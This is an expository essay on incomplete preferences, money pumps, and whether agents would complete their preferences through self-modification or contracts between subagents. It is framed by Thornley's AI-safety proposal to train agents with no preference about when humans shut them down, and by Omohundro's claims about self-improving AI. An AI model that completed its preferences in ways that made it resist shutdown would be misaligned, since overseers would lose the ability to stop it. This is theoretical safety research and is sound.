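# Whether agents with incomplete preferences have reason to complete them

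## Preference gaps, subagents and what it means to complete a preference

An agent has complete preferences when, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Completeness is an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity chooses as though it were maximizing the expected value of a single numerical function, called its utility function. If an agent's preferences are incomplete, then for some pair of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them, and adding a small bonus to one does not make the agent prefer it.

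Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether such an agent is making a mistake. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a version of the theory that drops the axiom. Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms and found it hard to accept even as an ideal, in a passage that Lederman quotes at the start of *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023).

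A newer dispute is about what an agent with incomplete preferences would do about them. According to one argument, such an agent does worse by its own standards, so it has reason to change its preferences or bind itself until it maximizes a single utility function. Much of the recent debate comes from AI safety, where the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training artificial agents to have no preference about when humans shut them down, which requires incomplete preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) gives the current version of the proposal. Wentworth and Lorell objected to an earlier version in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), arguing that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them.

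### A dollar that settles nothing

Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* gives the example of someone torn between an all-expenses-paid ski vacation in the Alps (A) and an all-expenses-paid beach vacation (B). Adding a dollar to the ski vacation gives a third option, A+. The person prefers A+ to A, but the extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between skiing and the beach, so the person has no preference between A+ and B either.

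Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines strict preference, indifference and preference gaps using one relation, "at least as preferred as". An agent strictly prefers X to Y when X is at least as preferred as Y but Y is not at least as preferred as X. The agent is indifferent between X and Y when each is at least as preferred as the other, and has a preference gap between them when neither is at least as preferred as the other.

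The distinction between indifference and a preference gap is clear, but it is not obvious that it makes a difference to anything. Gustafsson points out that one could take an ordinary expected utility maximizer, relabel every indifference as a gap, and get an agent no more exploitable than before. Small changes to the options give the distinction content. If an agent is indifferent between two ten-dollar bills, adding a cent to either one makes the agent prefer it. A gap persists through at least some improvement or worsening of one of the options. Gustafsson stipulates this, so a supposed gap that any worsening would break can count as indifference.

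Preference gaps can be local or global. Thornley has no preference between pistachio ice cream and mint, and adding chocolate chips to the mint does not create one. This gap is local because adding raisins to the mint would make Thornley prefer the pistachio. The artificial agents of the shutdown proposal are supposed to have global gaps, which means that no improvement, however large, makes them prefer a longer run to a shorter one or the reverse.

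The options A, A+ and B are enough to rule out a utility function. Suppose a function u gave one option a higher number than another exactly when the agent preferred the first.

1. The agent prefers neither A nor B to the other, so u(A) = u(B).
2. The agent prefers neither A+ nor B to the other, so u(A+) = u(B), and therefore u(A+) = u(A).
3. But the agent prefers A+ to A, so u(A+) > u(A), which contradicts line 2.

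Wentworth and Lorell also argue the converse, that if an agent's preferences over finitely many options contain no such trio, a utility function does exist. Suppose the preferences are transitive and contain no trio. If the agent has no preference between X and Y and none between Y and Z, then it has none between X and Z, since otherwise the three would form a trio with Y as the odd one out. The options therefore fall into levels, and numbering the levels in order of preference gives the utility function. So an agent whose only missing preferences are between options on the same level already behaves like a maximizer.

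### Several functions in place of one

If one function cannot do the job, several can. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the general result for lotteries, meaning probability distributions over prizes. Suppose the agent's preferences satisfy continuity and independence, where independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery leaves their ranking alone. Suppose also that the prizes form a compact space, as any finite set does. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that

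p is at least as preferred as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under lottery p. Strict preference then requires that no function in the set rank p lower than q and that at least one rank it higher. This is the condition of unanimity.

Two utility functions are enough to represent the preferences among the vacations. The first assigns 0 to the beach (B), 1 to skiing (A) and 2 to skiing plus a dollar (A+). The second assigns 1 to A, 2 to A+ and 3 to B. Both rank A+ above A, but the first ranks B below both and the second ranks it above both, so there is a preference gap between B and each of the other two.

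We can think of each function as a subagent, like a committee member with complete preferences of its own. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Manolo 2002), an earlier draft of the Dubra paper under a pseudonym, mentions a literal case: coalitions in bargaining games, where each function belongs to an actual member. But the draft also covers a single undecided person, whose functions may just be different ways of weighing snow against sun.

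The mathematics gives a good reason not to take the committee of subagents too seriously. The average of the two vacation functions assigns 1 to skiing, 1.5 to the beach and 2 to skiing plus a dollar. Adding this average to the set as a third subagent leaves the represented preferences unchanged, because whenever the original two functions both rank one lottery at least as high as another, so does their average. The uniqueness theorem in the draft generalizes this result. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed family of functions under positive weighting, addition and the adding of constants. A committee of two and a committee of three can thus describe the same agent. If the subagents were separate minds, there would be a fact about how many there are, but the preferences don't determine the number.

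Lotteries add a complication. Lederman imagines a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no view about gaining four apples for two oranges, or four oranges for two apples. A fair coin flip between these two trades yields, on average, one extra apple and one extra orange. If one function counts apples and the other counts oranges, both rank the coin flip above not trading. Yet however the coin lands, the consumer ends up with a trade they did not prefer to what they had. Lederman finds this ranking implausible enough to motivate a theory that gives up independence, contrary to the dominant approach in economics. The dispute does not affect the trio, which involves no lotteries, but it does affect any argument in which subagents judge gambles by their expected value.

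### What the agent does inside a gap

Incomplete preferences do not determine behavior by themselves. Someone who holds a voucher for A and has no preference between A and B must still accept or refuse an offer to swap it for B.

One policy is a veto rule, under which the agent keeps what it has, here the voucher, unless every subagent accepts the exchange. Wentworth and Lorell assume a rule of this kind, and Mandler gives a rationale for it in *Economics without Preferences*. An agent that chooses arbitrarily where it has no preference puts at risk the goals it does have. It could swap A+ for B, then B for A, and end up a dollar poorer. Money pumps use swaps like these in a series of offers that can lead an agent to something worse than it could have had. Sticking to the status quo removes this danger, but it also makes the agent's holdings depend on history, since an agent that starts with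 a ski voucher keeps it and one that starts with a beach voucher keeps that. The rule also needs a status quo, and Thornley objects that some menus do not have an obvious one.

A more permissive policy is to take any maximal option, meaning one to which the agent strictly prefers no other option on the menu. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, distinguish a maximal option from a maximum, which must be at least as preferred as every other option. The menu of A, A+ and B has no maximum but two maximal options, A+ and B, so the agent may take either of those but not A. If A+ is removed, A becomes permissible.

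Maximality only determines what the agent may choose. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) borrows the philosopher Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the ones they require, and the ones the agent actually makes. Someone who goes to the beach every year out of habit can satisfy maximality without preferring the beach.

Maximality can also be more permissive than the committee picture suggests. Doody describes a choice of dessert in which the options are a delicious but unhealthy apple pie, a healthy but dull bowl of blueberries, and a cantaloupe cake that is barely tastier than the blueberries and barely healthier than the pie. The agent has a preference gap between each pair, so all three are maximal. But the cake doesn't come first on any reasonable weighting of taste against health. The agent may therefore eat the cake if any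 maximal option is permitted, but not if at least one subagent must rank the chosen option first.

The agent can also choose at random. Thornley defines preference in these terms. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. One attraction of this definition is that gaps show up in behavior. Ok and Tserenjigmid give an example of the same trio in choice data, with an agent that picks x over y half the time, x over z half the time, and y over z always. Indifference cannot explain this pattern, because an agent indifferent between x and y and between x and z would also be indifferent between y and z. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, had already shown that an observer may be able to tell indifference from a preference gap by choices alone, and Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing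 Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, studied the problem with data from a lab experiment on choice without risk.

Arguments about completion depend heavily on which of these policies they assume. An agent that swaps freely inside its gaps can trade A+ for B and then B for A. A veto agent never does this, but it also never trades A for B and then B for A+, so its typical problem is missing out on gains. The habitual beachgoer has a gap if preference is a state of mind, but not on Thornley's behavioral definition.

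### Filling the gap

A completion is a ranking without gaps that keeps every strict preference the agent already had. For the vacations the only constraint is that A+ stays above A. Leaving ties aside, there are three completions: the beach goes on top, in the middle or at the bottom. (Ties would add two more, with B level with A+ or with A.)

Completions exist under mild conditions. Petersen cites a result of Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura that a complete and transitive extension exists exactly when the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. For lotteries, one also wants the completion to be represented by an expected utility function. Aumann looked for a function that assigns a higher expected value to p than to q whenever the agent prefers p, without requiring the reverse. In a published correction, Aumann (1964) conceded that one of the original theorems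 was false as stated and repaired it with stronger assumptions. Manolo shows that such a function always exists under the conditions of the multi-utility theorem, essentially by adding up the subagents' utilities with positive weights.

If the vacation function that puts the beach last gets weight w and the one that puts it first gets 1 − w, then skiing scores 1, skiing plus a dollar scores 2, and the beach scores 3(1 − w). The beach ranks first if w is below one third, second if w is between one third and two thirds, and last if w is above two thirds. Choosing a completion of this kind amounts to choosing how much weight each subagent gets.

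The agent's present preferences don't determine the weight. Every completion preserves all the agent's strict preferences, and choosing by any completion leads the agent to a maximal option. But a completed ranking loses information, because it doesn't show which preferences the agent already had and which the completion added. The number of completions also grows quickly with the number of options. An agent of Thornley's kind with ten ranked short lives and ten ranked long ones, and no preference between a short life and a long one, has 184,756 completions without ties.

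### Three ways to become complete

Wentworth and Lorell write of a system that can "contract/precommit/self-modify" its way to more complete preferences. The slashes hide differences that matter.

An agent that rewrites its preferences ends up wanting different things. After the change, the torn vacationer really does rank the beach between the two ski packages, and no longer has a gap that could tempt them. But they have to decide whether to make that change using their old preferences, which still contain the gap.

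An agent can bind itself to a policy and still have incomplete preferences. The policy settles each choice as some completion would, provided the agent follows it when the time comes to choose. The agent could also adopt a policy that matches no completion, such as never accepting A after giving up A+. This prevents the loss of the dollar and leaves the choice between skiing and the beach open.

The remaining possibility is that something outside the agent completes its preferences, such as a designer, a training process, a market or natural selection. Wentworth and Lorell consider this because the subagents in their model, oddly, ignore the future while trading but think ahead when they sign a contract. A designer could think ahead for them, and evolution or the gradient descent that trains neural networks could serve the same purpose. The result then depends on which behavior the outside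 process rewards, not on whether the agent has any reason to change, and a process can reward gaps as well as remove them. For example, Thornley's training method gives agents less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, to make them choose at random between short and long ones. Thornley reports that it worked well in simple reinforcement learning agents.

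## The losses that are said to give an agent a reason to change

The claim that an agent would repair its own preferences is older than the dispute about gaps in them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made it in two talks about AI systems that can modify themselves. In the first, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro defines a vulnerability as something that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own perspective. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will end up back where they started, with less time and fuel, after driving to each city in turn.

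On this view, a self-improving system would look for its vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them. In the second talk, given in 2008 and published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro expects the system to try "to eliminate all irrationalities" in itself, as long as the repairs don't use too many resources. The result would be an agent that maximizes expected utility.

Omohundro doesn't discuss gaps in either talk. His examples are cycles and "Dutch bets", which are sets of bets that an agent accepts and then loses on, whatever happens. Removing every cycle from an agent's preferences doesn't fill any gaps. The torn vacationer of the previous section, for example, prefers A+ to A and has no other preference, so there is no cycle to remove. According to Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Omohundro also ignores completeness in the paper behind the first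 talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), and so treats any transitive ranking as though it had no gaps.

In the 2008 talk, Omohundro also gives a reason for an agent to leave its preferences alone. He calls self-modification "a very sensitive and very important action", because a change that subtly alters a system's goals could make it act badly, by its present standards, for its entire future. An agent with incomplete preferences has no single utility function to protect, but completing them still changes what it wants.

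Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) also starts from a cycle. Someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts two free swaps and gets the mushroom slice back. Yudkowsky concludes that there must be "some better way I could reason", but doesn't say how to sort the preferences out or discuss an agent that rewrites itself.

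Another of Yudkowsky's examples comes closer to a gap. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, and ends up with five apples and one orange. Suppose Alice has no view about what an orange is worth in apples, and prefers a trade only if it gives her more of one fruit and no less of the other. Then none of the trades goes against her preferences, but together they leave her with three fewer apples.

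Yudkowsky concludes that if no exchange rate fits all of Alice's trades, she could have ended up with more fruit. But her trades can all fit one exchange rate even if her preferences remain incomplete. If she had refused all three trades, for example, she would have made the same choices as someone who values an orange at three and a half apples.

Yudkowsky refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the full argument. That theorem concerns dominated strategies, but Thornley points out that it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. So neither theorem shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences loses anything, and showing that requires constructing a case in which it does.

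### A dollar lost and a dollar missed

The standard money pump for gaps, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, needs only two offers. Someone holds a voucher for the ski vacation (A). They have a preference gap between A and the beach (B), and also between B and a ski vacation that is a dollar worse (A−). They know both offers in advance.

1. At the first node they can keep A, which ends the matter, or swap it for B.
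2. At the second node, which they reach only by swapping, they can keep B or swap it for A−.

A person who makes both swaps ends up with A− when they could have had A, even though neither swap goes against a preference. If they flip a fair coin at each node, they end up with A half the time, B a quarter of the time and A− a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds, each starting with a fresh voucher, they have a 94% chance of losing a dollar at least once.

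*Money-Pump Arguments* identifies the first of the two swaps as the mistake. At the second node the agent only turned down B, which it did not prefer to A−, so it has nothing to regret there. At the first node it gave up A, which it does prefer to the A− it ended up with. An agent could avoid ending up with A− by always keeping B at the second node, but it would then get B, which it doesn't prefer to A− either. If it declines the first offer instead, it keeps A, which it does prefer to A−.

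If the second offer is A+, the ski vacation with an extra dollar, instead of A−, the coin-flipper keeps A half the time and so misses an available improvement. An agent that follows the veto rule misses it every time. One of its subagents ranks the beach first, but the other ranks it last and vetoes the swap from A to B at the first node. The agent therefore keeps A, even though both subagents rank A+ above it.

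Some agents can solve this problem by looking ahead. If an agent is willing to take any maximal option, it can see that the first swap leads to B or A+. Neither is worse than A, and A+ is better, so the agent has good reason to swap.

The veto agent is in a worse position, because foresight doesn't help it. If the agent held B, the subagent that ranks the beach first would veto the swap to A+. The other subagent foresees that the first swap would therefore leave the agent with B, so it vetoes that swap as before. Both subagents would gain from the two swaps together, but they can't agree to them one at a time.

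### When preferences force a loss

Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. It is non-forcing if rationality always permits going along but doesn't always require it.

Cyclic preferences allow forcing pumps, even against an agent that looks ahead. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers even A− to B. It holds A and will be offered A−, then B, then C in exchange for it, but accepting any offer ends the series. We can work out its choices by reasoning backward from the last offer.

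1. At the third offer the agent would take C, since it prefers C to A.
2. At the second offer, refusing therefore means ending up with C. It prefers B to C, so it would take B.
3. At the first offer, refusing therefore means ending up with B. It prefers A− to B, so it takes A−.

The agent pays for something it could have kept for free, and a strict preference drives each step.

Gaps alone can't force an agent into a loss, at least where its strict preferences are transitive and no chance events are involved. Suppose that at each node the agent heads for whichever reachable outcome ranks highest in any given completion of its preferences. Since a completion keeps every strict preference, the agent never acts against one, and it ends up with an option that was maximal at the start. So in every pump of this kind, the agent's preferences allow a way to avoid the loss. The completion is only used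 to prove that this way exists, and the agent can take it without adopting the completion.

An exploiter also can't count on profiting from a non-forcing pump. In the worsening case, the exploiter hopes to give back the ski voucher minus a dollar, but may end up having only traded a beach vacation for a ski vacation. Gustafsson notes that this trade need not be in the exploiter's interest or against the agent's.

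### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson nevertheless argues that gaps in preferences are irrational. His argument starts with the worsening pump and adds premises about rational choice until it yields a forcing pump.

1. What is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. (Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.) At the second node A is gone, and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−, so taking A− is not irrational.
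2. Making both swaps is irrational, because the agent knowingly ends up with A− when it could have had A.
3. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then some choice in the sequence is irrational. Here it must be the first swap.
4. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent in fact goes on to do. So the first swap is irrational even if the agent would have kept B.

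The result is a cautious rule that an agent should keep what it has if giving it up would lead to a later choice between a worse version of it and something the agent doesn't prefer to that worse version. The rule protects the agent from the worsening pump, but Gustafsson then constructs a case that exploits the rule.

The agent again holds A, and this time it may get four offers: the ski vacation minus a dollar (A−), the ski vacation minus two dollars (A−−), the beach (B), and the beach minus a dollar (B−). Accepting one ends the series. None of these small differences gives the agent a preference between skiing and the beach.

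1. At the fourth offer the agent has a gap between A and B−, so it might take either.
2. At the third offer, refusing risks ending up with B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything it prefers to B. Caution requires it to take B.
3. At the second offer the choice is therefore between A−− and B. This is another gap, so it might take either.
4. At the first offer, refusing risks ending up with A−−, which is worse than A−, and can't lead to anything it prefers to A−. Caution requires it to take A−.

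So the agent pays a dollar, in effect to avoid a choice it doesn't trust itself to make well, although it could have refused all four offers and kept A.

The trap works only if the gap persists when either option gets worse. Gustafsson's stipulation about gaps guarantees this for only one of the options. For the other, the argument relies on a further requirement of rationality, that whatever makes two options hard to compare should work in both directions. To get from the loss to the conclusion that the preferences are irrational, the argument adds a final premise that if preferences force an agent to be irrational in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

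Gustafsson reports an objection by Wlodek Rabinowicz to the third step in deriving the rule of caution. Rabinowicz treats the agent as undecided between two complete rankings, one with the beach on top and one with the beach at the bottom. The swap from A to B is an improvement on the first ranking, and the swap from B to A− is an improvement on the second. But on both rankings, making both swaps is worse than making neither. On this view, a sequence can be irrational even though neither swap is. Gustafsson replies that a prohibition on the sequence would be pointless because there is no moment at which it would guide the agent away from completing the sequence.

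That reply depends on the separability premise, and much of the later dispute is about whether an agent may let the options it has already turned down guide its later choices. Thornley thinks it may, and proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has turned down. Gustafsson rejects such policies. Without separability, the agent can rule out A− at the second node, and the rule of caution loses its support. So the gaps force the agent to lose the dollar only in combination with a contested view of how to choose, and an agent that chooses differently can keep the gaps without losing the dollar.

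### Indecision as a cost in itself

An agent might also want to fill the gaps in its preferences because it dislikes being undecided, whether or not anyone is running a money pump against it. Danan, Guerdjikova and Zimper, in *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment*, model someone who chooses a menu now and an option from it later. They are unsure what their later preferences will be, and expect to still be unsure when they choose the option. They dislike choosing between options they can't rank with certainty, and they ignore any option that is worse than another on the menu whatever their later preferences are.

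The model links this aversion to a preference for commitment. Someone with this aversion may prefer a travel agent who sells only ski vacations to one who sells both kinds, because the shorter list spares them the choice. Adding the ski vacation minus a dollar to the list would make no difference, since they would ignore it.

But indecision can also have the opposite effect. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* studies an agent that leaves its options open whenever it is in doubt. Under standard assumptions, even the slightest indecisiveness makes this agent prefer flexibility, so it would want the travel agent with the longer list.

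Both agents have incomplete preferences, so incompleteness alone can't explain why only one wants to be bound. The agents also differ in whether they mind being undecided, and an agent that doesn't mind suffers no loss of this kind. Even the agent that wants to be bound gets what it wants by removing options, without changing how it ranks vacations.

### From a possible loss to a reason to change

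Gustafsson's argument is meant to show that incomplete preferences are irrational, not that an agent with them is likely to lose anything. Gustafsson says it doesn't matter how likely an agent is to meet a money pump, because rationality shouldn't depend on luck. But an agent deciding whether to rewrite itself needs to know whether doing so would better satisfy its current preferences. The answer depends heavily on how often it would meet money pumps, how much it would lose to them, and what it would give up by rewriting itself.

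Completing its preferences could take an agent little effort, because it doesn't have to form an opinion about every pair of options in advance. Gustafsson compares this to a calculator, which stores a method for adding rather than a list of all possible sums. Omohundro's warning about altered goals counts against completing them. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, adds that an AI would have reason to fear more capable systems, including those its own self-improvement produced. Salib's argument is about capability in general, so it applies to filling gaps in preferences only if doing so is part of a larger upgrade.

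Completing one's preferences might not be worthwhile even if it took no effort. The vacationer in the worsening pump could complete theirs in two ways. If they rank skiing above the beach, they will keep A. If they rank the beach above skiing, they will swap A for B and keep B. Either way, they will never end up with A−. But they don't currently prefer B to A−, so ranking the beach first would protect them from the loss without giving them anything they now prefer to it. Ranking skiing first would give them A, which they do prefer to A−, but they could also get A by declining the first offer and leaving their preferences as they are.

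Gustafsson remarks about cyclic preferences that if an agent has to give up its preferences to avoid a money pump, the argument against those preferences has succeeded. Given Gustafsson's other premises, an agent with cyclic preferences who looks ahead does have to give them up. For an agent with gaps in its preferences, someone still needs to show that every less drastic remedy fails, including looking ahead, refusing the first swap and following a policy like Thornley's. The most promising case for showing this is the veto agent that misses A+, since foresight doesn't help it and it already refuses the swap. It needs either a different rule for choosing or some way to stop the subagent that ranks the beach first from vetoing the second swap.

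## The contract that completes a committee's preferences

A contract between the subagents could prevent that second veto. Before either offer arrives, the subagent that ranks the beach last promises to allow the swap from skiing (A) to the beach (B). In return, the subagent that ranks the beach first promises to allow the swap from the beach to skiing plus a dollar (A+). If both keep their word, the vacationer ends up with A+, which both rank above A.

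In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell generalize this idea. They argue that a system with incomplete preferences can do better, by those same preferences, if its subagents sign contracts like this one, and that the contracts leave the system with a single utility function. They credit the idea to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who used it to talk Wentworth out of the opposite view.

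### A committee that seemed to waste nothing

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes someone who likes any topping better than plain cheese pizza, and likes pepperoni and mushroom together best. If they have pepperoni alone or mushroom alone, they won't trade one for the other. A utility function could rank either topping above the other and still be consistent with all their preferences. But Wentworth objects that either ranking would imply a hidden preference between the toppings, when the person really prefers to keep the one they have.

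Wentworth models the person as a committee instead. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and the committee makes a change only if it leaves neither member worse off. Any preferences without cycles over finitely many options can be modeled this way. The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences, which is one for a plain ranking from best to worst and two for the pizza eater. Nobody can pump money out of such a committee, because its choices never form a cycle. Wentworth concluded that it doesn't waste resources either, and that arguments about exploitation and waste therefore support committees rather than single utility functions.

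Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) reconstructs the conversation that changed Wentworth's mind. In it, Wentworth calls a system weakly efficient if nobody can pump resources out of it, and strongly efficient if it also never passes up a guaranteed gain. He thinks groups of agents are usually only weakly efficient.

Suppose two traders, Alice and Bob, receive two offers. The first takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms. The second gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, although accepting both would have gained them two peppers overall. Soares replies that sensible traders would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, so each would gain one pepper.

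Wentworth points out that this requires a side payment. Soares thinks agents would fight to make side payments possible but could manage without them. Suppose Alice and Bob know that they will get one of two offers, with equal probability. Either Alice gains a million dollars and Bob loses one dollar, or the other way round. They can't pay each other anything. They can still agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, and the agreement is worth almost half a million dollars to each in expectation, although one of them will end up losing a dollar and gaining nothing.

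### John and David share a pizza

Wentworth and Lorell make the argument with themselves as the committee. John and David have to agree on a pizza. Both like cheese least and sausage best, but they rank the toppings in between differently.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

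From time to time they get a chance to replace the pizza they have, and either of them can veto the replacement. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy. David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. (Mushroom plays the part of the ski vacation here, pepperoni that of skiing plus a dollar, and anchovy that of the beach.)

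The obvious contract is for both to give up these vetoes. They would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, which completes their shared preferences. Whether both gain depends on which offers they expect.

Suppose they start with a mushroom pizza or an anchovy pizza, with even odds, and get at most one offer. If they start with mushroom, they are always offered anchovy. If they start with anchovy, they are offered pepperoni with probability 1/4.

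If they keep their vetoes, they eat whatever they start with. John's expected utility is 1.5, halfway between 2 and 1, and David's is 2. If they drop both vetoes, every mushroom pizza turns into an anchovy pizza, while only a quarter of the anchovy pizzas turn into pepperoni, so they end up with anchovy seven times out of eight. David's expected utility rises to 2.875, but John's falls to 1.25, so John has no reason to sign.

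Wentworth and Lorell solve this by adding a lottery to the contract. As soon as John and David sign, a random draw determines which promises bind them. In this case David's promise should always bind, and John's should bind with probability 1/4.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Both drop their vetoes | 0 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 1.25 | 2.875 |
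| John drops his with probability 1/4, David always | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1.625 | 2.125 |

The contract moves a 1/8 chance from mushroom to anchovy and a 1/8 chance from anchovy to pepperoni, so anchovy is as likely as before. Overall, the contract replaces a 1/8 chance of mushroom with a 1/8 chance of pepperoni. Each committee member values pepperoni one unit above mushroom, so each member's expected utility rises by 1/8.

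John and David disagree about anchovy, so it helps to keep its probability fixed. The contract then benefits anyone who ranks pepperoni above mushroom, however much they love or hate anchovy. The number of subagents we use to represent the committee doesn't matter either. A third member whose utilities were the average of John's and David's would also gain 1/8.

If we do know the utilities, other contracts also work. When David's promise always binds and John's binds with probability p, John's expected utility is 1.75 − p/2 and David's is 1.875 + p. Both do better than with their vetoes when p is between 1/8 and 1/2. Within that range, John prefers a lower p and David a higher one. Soares suggests that in some bargaining games a fair deal gives each party a utility halfway between their best and worst deals. Here that would make p equal to 5/16, not the 1/4 that keeps anchovy fixed, so John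 and David might not sign the contract with p = 1/4. In the argument, that contract serves only to prove that at least one contract would make them both better off.

There is only one offer in this example, so they can go from mushroom to anchovy or from anchovy to pepperoni, but never from mushroom to pepperoni. Whenever the contract changes what they eat, one of them gets a pizza he likes less than the one he would have kept. They both gain only in the sense that they prefer the new odds before they know which pizza they will start with.

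This loss differs in kind from the vacationer's. The vacationer kept both vetoes and got A when a different course would certainly have led to A+, so vetoing was a dominated strategy. John and David's vetoes never leave them with a pizza they both like less than one they could have had, but they do miss a better lottery over pizzas. The argument therefore applies even without a money pump, but it works only if John signs the contract before he is holding the mushroom pizza.

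### Finding the right odds

The trick works for any trio like A, A+ and B, in which the agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. The contract adds a preference for B over A with probability p, and a preference for A+ over B with probability q. Raising p makes the agent end up with B more often, and raising q makes it end up with B less often. Both changes are continuous. To find a contract that keeps B as frequent as it was:

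1. Set both p and q to 1, and check whether the agent ends up with B more or less often than it did originally. If B is exactly as frequent as before, there is nothing to adjust.
2. If B is more frequent, leave q at 1 and lower p. At p = 0 the agent has a new way out of B and no new way in, so B is less frequent than it was originally. By the intermediate value theorem, some p between 0 and 1 makes it exactly as frequent.
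3. If B is less frequent, leave p at 1 and lower q instead. The same reasoning gives a suitable q.

The one-offer case needed the adjustment to p, but the case in *Why Not Subagents?*, where John and David get three random offers, needs the adjustment to q. Suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the four pizzas they don't have. With both vetoes in place, they finish with mushroom 4 times in 64, anchovy 9 times, pepperoni 14 times and sausage 37 times. If they drop both vetoes, these numbers become 1, 7, 19 and 37. This makes anchovy rarer, so John's promise should always bind and David's should bind with probability 2/3. The numbers are then 1, 9, 17 and 37, which differ from the original odds only by moving 3/64 from mushroom to pepperoni.

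In this case they could also have dropped both vetoes outright. John would then gain 7/64 and David 1/64, compared with 3/64 each under the randomized contract.

The contract works only if there is some chance of both kinds of offer. In the one-offer case, John and David each gain half the probability that a pair holding anchovy is offered pepperoni. If that probability were zero, David's promise would be worthless and John would get nothing in return for his. The pair would have the same incomplete preferences, but they would lose nothing by them and would have no contract to sign. So the gain that Wentworth and Lorell promise depends on the agent's environment as well as its preferences.

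### Strong and weak incompleteness

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if they contain a trio of this kind, and weakly incomplete if they have gaps but no such trio. The options a strongly incomplete agent might get include the slightly better or worse one that reveals its preference gap. A weakly incomplete agent's missing preferences work like indifference.

By this test, the pizza eater of *Why Subagents?* is only weakly incomplete. They have no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, but they rank both above cheese and below the two toppings together. A utility function that assigns 0 to cheese, 1 to each single topping and 2 to the combination fits these preferences. The contract argument therefore doesn't affect the 2019 example, but the example also doesn't show that a committee can have preferences no utility function fits. To show that, we would have to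 add an option such as a slightly better pepperoni pizza, which the person prefers to the ordinary one but still won't swap for mushroom.

Without a trio, the options fall into levels that a utility function can number, as the one-offer pizza contract illustrates. Three times in four, only David's promise binds. The pair then prefer pepperoni to both mushroom and anchovy, but still have no preference between those two. From lowest to highest, their levels are cheese, then mushroom and anchovy together, then pepperoni, then sausage. The rest of the time, both promises bind and each pizza has its own level. Every result of the draw gives them a utility function, though not always the same one. This depends on the recipe leaving either p or q at 1, which ensures that at least one promise binds, and one is enough to remove the trio.

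"Utility maximizer" is used slightly loosely here. A textbook maximizer that is indifferent between mushroom and anchovy will swap them in either direction, while John and David may refuse to swap them at all. Wentworth and Lorell don't think the distinction matters in practice, because the two kinds of maximizer behave alike if an agent wants some tiny payment before it trades.

### Why only complete preferences would be stable

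If an agent's preferences are strongly incomplete, some contract would improve its prospects by its own standards. Otherwise, it already has a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because the agent always has an incentive to replace them, and that only a utility maximizer's preferences are stable. Weakly incomplete preferences are also stable, but they fit a utility function, so they are effectively a utility maximizer's preferences.

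An agent with many options may have many trios, and a promise that breaks up one of them can change the agent's preferences between other pairs of options. Suppose the menu also includes olives, which John and David both like a little less than anchovy, but which David likes more than pepperoni. If David promises to let pepperoni replace anchovy, then the pair prefer pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to olives. For their preferences to stay transitive, they must also prefer pepperoni to olives, so David loses his veto over replacing olives with pepperoni, even though that veto wasn't part of the contract.

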